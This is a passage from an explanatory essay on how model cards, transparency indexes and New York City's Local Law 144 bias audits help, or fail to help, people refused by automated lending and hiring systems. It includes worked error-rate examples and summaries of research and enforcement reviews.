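| Factors, metrics, quantitative analyses | Error rates, broken down by group | Estimating how often refusals like theirs are wrong |
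| Evaluation data, training data | Records used to test and build the model | Seeing whether people like them were included |
| Ethical considerations, caveats | Known risks and untested groups | Learning that nobody tested the model on people like them |

One of the paper's examples is a card for a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The card shows that the first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". If a website had blocked someone's harmless comment containing one of these words, they could have learned from the card that the program was a likely cause.

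Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for model cards, with machine learning practitioners first and people affected by a model last, though they expect affected people to use the cards to "pursue remedies". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Companies may also leave out proprietary details. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty.

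### From an error rate to one refusal

Suppose Ana's lender publishes a model card with separate results for applicants who have lived at the same address for at least two years (group A) and those who have moved more recently (group B). In both groups, 80% of applicants are creditworthy, and the model refuses 90% of the others. It refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B.

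| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 800 | 800 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 80 | 160 |
| Not creditworthy and refused | 180 | 180 |
| All refusals | 260 | 340 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 31% | 47% |

If c is the creditworthy share, w the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, and r the share of others whom it refuses, the last row is

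c·w ÷ (c·w + (1 − c)·r)

A refused applicant who reads "20%" on the card could easily mistake it for the chance that their own refusal was wrong, which is 47%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing both the false negative rate (here 20%) and the false omission rate (here 47%). If the card followed their advice, the applicant wouldn't have to calculate the second figure.

These are good reasons to ask for a review, since almost half of the people refused in group B were creditworthy. But the 47% figure doesn't show whether any particular refusal was wrong. It applies to Ana, whose file contains two false entries, because she has lived at her address for a year. It applies equally to the applicant who moved for a permanent job and to someone who moved last month and would never repay.

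The comparison between groups also depends on the share of applicants in each group who are creditworthy, which the card may leave out. If half of the applicants in group B were creditworthy, the same error rates would make 100 of 550 refusals wrong, or 18%. Creditworthy people in group B would still be twice as likely to be refused as those in group A, but a refusal in group B would be less likely to be a mistake than one in group A.

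If a model card gave only overall accuracy, readers would see that the model is right about 86% of the 2,000 applicants, but not that 40% of its refusals are wrong.

Small samples also make the error rates on a card less reliable. If the lender had tested the model on ten creditworthy people from group B and it refused two, the card would also show 20%. But a model that refuses 10% of such people overall would refuse two or more in a sample of ten about a quarter of the time. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want cards to include the margin of uncertainty.

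To find out how many of its refusals are wrong, the lender could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, at its own expense.

### How much the published documents contain

Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022 (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

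| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and much less often how well it worked. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, which is about 4% of all cards. These results tended to cover the whole test set without a breakdown by group, so a reader could not do the calculation above.

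These cards are now four years old, and most of the models were unrelated to credit or hiring. A bank that decides on thousands of loans has more reason to test its model than a hobbyist who uploads one, but it may have less reason to publish the results.

Large AI companies do not disclose much more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers earned one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

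Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index, which has new indicators and covers different companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but no longer did so in 2025.

The index would help Ana little even if every company scored 100. It measures what developers disclose about their models in general, and it does not cover credit scores. If her lender used IBM's model to write its refusal letters, she could not tell from IBM's score of 95 whether her letter was accurate.

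### What readers make of a card

Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that cards influence developers who are choosing a model. An applicant does not choose the model, and needs to understand what the card implies about a decision someone else has made.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work without formal training in it. Everyone read a standard card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Several thought it was a general tool for sorting text, and some who got it right were only guessing.

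The analysts then tried an interactive version with less jargon, explanations of the charts and a box for entering their own sentences. It also showed how well the model performed on sentences about particular groups. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. Practice may explain some of this, because they all saw the standard card first and received a demonstration of the interactive one.

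The parts most relevant to bias were the least successful. Only four analysts thought the examples on sensitive topics could prompt discussion of ethics. One analyst read "bias" as a technical term that had "nothing to do with like, discrimination and ruining people's lives". An expert in the first study thought the model performed well for one group, until they noticed how few examples the figure was based on.

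If a lender published an interactive card of this kind, it would give people what-if access to its model, with the same risk that someone could copy the model. But many of the improvements were plain wording and short summaries, which would reveal nothing secret.

These participants were professionals assessing a tool for their own work, and a refused applicant would probably understand the standard card no better than they did. New York City's experience is closer to Ana's situation, because documents about whole models have been made available there to ordinary job seekers.

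### New York's published bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. These audits are meant for the public, unlike the confidential ones described earlier.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

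An impact ratio compares selection rates and doesn't measure mistakes. If a tool selects 50 men and 40 women from equally large groups of applicants, the ratio is 0.8. The tool made no mistakes if those were the only qualified applicants, but if 50 women were qualified, it wrongly rejected at least ten of them. The ratio is the same in both cases, so a rejected woman cannot use it to work out how likely it is that her rejection was wrong.

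The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the hiring software that filtered out iTutorGroup's older applicants could have passed such an audit with perfect ratios.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 trained students searched for documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Students often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports were.

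A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same tool, and only one might have to publish an audit. A rejected applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer used no such tool, thought the law did not apply, or hid a bad result.

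Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports found explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The reports did not have to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disadvantage. They also included no information on how biased the human alternative was, and an employer need not offer that alternative unless another law requires it.

### Good ratios and missing people

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The low count may reflect which audits employers chose to publish. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

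In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and they vary independently, about half of reports that size will include at least one.

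In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the ratios left these people out. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%.

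Some audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law lets employers rely on pooled data from other companies that use the same tool, so an employer's report may include hardly any data on its own applicants. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data. One audit gave invented applicants random scores, which favour no group on average, whether or not the real tool does.

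### Whether applicants used the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the city checked the published audits of 32 companies, it found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

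Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 depends mainly on complaints, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, puts the total at two in two years. By comparison, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 2,494 complaints under all its worker protection laws in 2025.

The complaints system partly explains why only two complaints arrived. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. But lost calls can't fully explain the low number, because even if three in four complaints went astray, two received would suggest that people had tried to make only about eight.

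A likelier reason is that applicants did not know they had anything to complain about. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that job applicants often do not know that AI tools screen them. Even an applicant who knew could complain under this law only about a missing audit or notice, and such a complaint would not get their application reconsidered.

None of these reviews measured how many real applicants read an audit. Wright and colleagues used students, Gerchick and colleagues analysed documents, and the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials and tested the hotline. The very small number of complaints suggests that few applicants acted on the audits, although some may have read one and decided not to apply.

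Researchers and campaigners found the published reports more useful. The city took the 32 companies it checked from publications by Cornell University, where Wright and colleagues recruited their students, and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works. Without the published reports, the Comptroller would have had much less to check. Like pooled individual explanations, the reports were most useful to people who could compare many cases.

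Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to investigate all 17 possible violations or to research why so few people complain. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations.
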